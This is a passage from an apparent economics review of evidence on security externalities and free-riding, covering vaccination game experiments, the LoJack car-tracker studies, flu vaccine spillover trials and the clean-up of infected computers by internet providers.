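Most players went in. The full rules were on their screens throughout the 60 rounds, so ignorance of the odds can't explain their choice. Many partners chose the lottery for them, although this lowered the partners' own payoff each round, apparently because they had realised it would tempt the first player to keep going in. When Plonsky and colleagues replaced the rare disaster with a rare prize, the first players became much less willing to go in, even though the lottery was now slightly better on average. Ignoring the rare event explains this difference, since boredom or kindness would have produced the same behaviour in both games.

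In an interdependent security game, a player who behaves like this acts as if p were smaller than it is, which lowers the threshold pL and everything that depends on it. People would then buy even less protection than in the selfish equilibrium. The standard experiments don't capture this effect because their losses are frequent. Plonsky and colleagues' results may understate it, since even a one-in-ten disaster is far more common than anything an airline faces.

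### Free-riding and concern for others in vaccination games

In the vaccination game, people should be less willing to vaccinate as more of the others do. *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* (Ibuka, Li and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a computer game in which groups repeatedly decided whether to vaccinate against influenza. Players were less likely to vaccinate when more of their group had done so in the previous round. Players who had caught the disease became more likely to vaccinate, much like the players who had suffered a loss in the baggage experiments.

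This is the clearest laboratory evidence for strategic substitutes, because it concerns the direction of the response and not just how many people vaccinate. It also separates free-riding from concern for others better than it may seem to. In Bauch and Earn's endemic model, a share 1 − v − 1/R0 of each generation catches the disease, so until the population reaches herd immunity each extra vaccination prevents exactly one infection. What changes with coverage is who avoids it. At R0 = 5:

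| Coverage (v) | Infections prevented in the person vaccinated | Infections prevented in others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A selfish person considers only their own benefit, shown in the middle column, so they become less willing to vaccinate as coverage rises. Someone who cared equally about everyone would be just as willing to vaccinate at 75% coverage as at zero, and would stop only at 80%, where one more vaccination protects nobody. A steady decline in willingness as others vaccinate therefore points to self-interest.

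*Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior*, by Gretchen Chapman and colleagues, assigned some players the role of the young, who spread most of the disease, and others the role of the elderly, who suffer most from it. When the researchers paid players for their own points, more elderly than young players vaccinated, as self-interest predicts. When they paid for the group's total, more young than elderly players vaccinated, which is better for the group. The result shows that players understood the externality and could act on it, but not that they cared about the elderly, because the second payment scheme gave the young a selfish reason to protect them.

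Robert Böhm, Cornelia Betsch and Lars Korn (2016) also ran an interactive vaccination game and, according to *Vaccination decisions under risk* (Hermanns and Kokot, 2026), traced reluctance to vaccinate partly to how much people care about others and partly to worries about side effects. *Heterogeneous vulnerability and vaccination behavior* (2025), an experiment with players who differ in how vulnerable they are, found that some people vaccinate whatever the others do. These people behave like the players who plan for the worst in Hargreaves Heap and Seven's model, and because of them, players on average respond less to other people's choices.

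Surveys about real vaccines are harder to interpret. *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* cites one in which parents said they would be less likely to vaccinate a child if most of the child's contacts were vaccinated. But *Using Smartphones to Study Vaccination Decisions in the Wild* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed. In some studies, people became more willing to vaccinate after learning about the benefits to others. In others, people became less willing after learning that herd immunity already protected them. These findings are compatible, since the first message appeals to concern for others and the second removes a selfish person's reason to vaccinate. Survey respondents also don't have to act on the intentions they state.

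Hermanns and Kokot ran a vaccination experiment in which nobody's choice affected anybody else, so it can't show whether people free-ride. They showed 2,701 people in seven European countries 25 icons, one of which stood for an infected person, and asked how many they wanted to meet. Each healthy contact earned 4 cents and meeting the infected one cost 20. Two-thirds of the participants could then pay 2 or 6 cents for a vaccine that cut the loss to 5 cents. Uptake was high and hardly depended on the price, and those who vaccinated went on to meet more people. This does point to a harm that the vaccination game leaves out. If a vaccine makes illness milder but doesn't stop transmission, the extra contacts put other people at risk.

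Payments, the usual remedy for free-riding, may also work differently outside the models. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults, in which one in seven were willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined when asked to consider being paid. Thinking about payment also lowered their belief that the vaccine was safe by 9 percentage points. These results reflect what people said, not whether they got vaccinated. In a field experiment in Sweden, by contrast, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021) offered randomly chosen people about $24 to get vaccinated, and uptake rose by about 4 percentage points.

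### Hidden trackers in cars

The best-known field measurement of a security externality is Ayres and Levitt's 1998 study of LoJack, a radio device installed in cars. Police can follow its signal once the owner reports a theft, and thieves can't tell which cars have one.

Ayres and Levitt estimated LoJack's effect on car theft by using the fact that it reached different cities in different years. Comparing cities with many and few LoJacks would be misleading, because owners buy more of them where theft is common. The timing of LoJack's arrival had little to do with local trends in theft, because the company needed the approval of state regulators and the cooperation of the police to enter a market. They found that car theft fell sharply after LoJack arrived, by about one theft a year for every three devices installed in large cities. Other kinds of crime didn't change appreciably, which suggests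 that thieves hadn't switched to burglary or robbery.

Buyers of car-tracking devices received less than a tenth of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more device was about fifteen times its cost, which is strong evidence of underinvestment. The benefit is so large partly because a tracked car can lead the police to the workshop where a gang dismantles stolen vehicles. But the study doesn't show how one owner responds to another's purchase. A small private benefit would keep sales low whether owners were free-riding or had never thought about their neighbours.

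A later study shows that LoJack can shift thefts to unprotected cars when thieves can tell which models have it. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) studied thefts after LoJack was fitted to certain new Ford models in some Mexican states but not others. Thieves could learn which models had it. Thefts of those models fell by 48% in the states with LoJack, but some thefts moved to the same models in neighbouring states without it.

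### Flu vaccines and people who don't get them

Mark Loeb and colleagues (2010) measured how vaccination benefits the unvaccinated in a randomised trial in 49 Hutterite colonies, small religious farming communities in western Canada. They gave children a flu vaccine in some colonies and a hepatitis A vaccine, which does not protect against flu, in the others. They tested the people who had received neither vaccine. Flu infected 3.1% of them in the flu-vaccine colonies and 7.6% in the hepatitis A colonies. After adjustment, vaccinating about four-fifths of the children against flu cut everybody else's risk of infection by 61%.

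The colonies were randomly assigned to a vaccine, so the difference is hard to explain by anything else. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 83%. The colonies are also unusually close-knit and isolated. In a city, where infection keeps arriving from outside, vaccinating the same number of children might protect their neighbours less.

Corey White (2021) compared how much flu vaccination rates mattered across the United States in years when the vaccine matched the circulating virus well and years when it matched poorly. Nobody knows how good the match will be when people decide whether to get vaccinated. White estimated that one more percentage point of coverage in a well-matched year prevents about 795 deaths and saves 14.5 million hours of work that would be lost to illness. That is roughly one death prevented for every 4,000 extra vaccinations. The estimate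 includes deaths prevented among the vaccinated as well as among others, so it measures the total benefit, not just the externality.

An older estimate is much larger but less certain. Japan vaccinated most of its schoolchildren against flu from the 1960s to the 1980s, and Thomas Reichert and colleagues (2001) found that winter deaths, mostly among the elderly, fell during the programme and rose after it wound down. They estimated that it prevented one death for every 420 children vaccinated. Much else changed in Japan over those decades, and a trend in one country can't separate the vaccine's effect from the effects of those other changes.

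These studies show that the externality in the vaccination game is real and sometimes large, which is a condition for free-riding to matter. They don't observe people deciding whether to get a vaccine, so the evidence on the size of free-riding comes from the experiments.

### Infected computers and internet providers

Evidence on computers is mostly about where infections are. Michel van Eeten and colleagues (2010) collected spam, which infected machines often send without their owners' knowledge, and traced the sending addresses to internet providers. About 50 providers accounted for around half of infected machines worldwide, and infection counts could differ a hundredfold between providers of similar size. Counting addresses is a crude measure, since one machine may use several addresses over time and several machines may share one. But differences that large suggest that a provider's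 actions matter a great deal, and that a few players could provide much of everyone's protection, as the hub could in the inoculation game.

Public help for owners of infected machines seems to do less. Conficker, a computer worm, still infected nearly a million machines six years after security researchers had taken control of the addresses the worm contacted for instructions. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used those contacts to compare how fast countries cleaned up. National centres set up to help owners remove infections had no visible effect. A country's general level of computer development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more. A comparison between countries could miss a small effect, or an effect the centres had on other infections.

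Orçun Çetin and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised experiment with an internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, a program that takes over cameras and routers to attack other people's websites. The owners had little reason to act, because most of the harm fell on strangers. The provider emailed some customers and cut others off from most of the internet until they had dealt with the problem. Of those it cut off, 92% had cleaned their devices within two weeks. The emails made no detectable difference compared with doing nothing. Even without any warning, between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared, because restarting a device removes Mirai. Cutting customers off therefore accounts for only part of the 92%.
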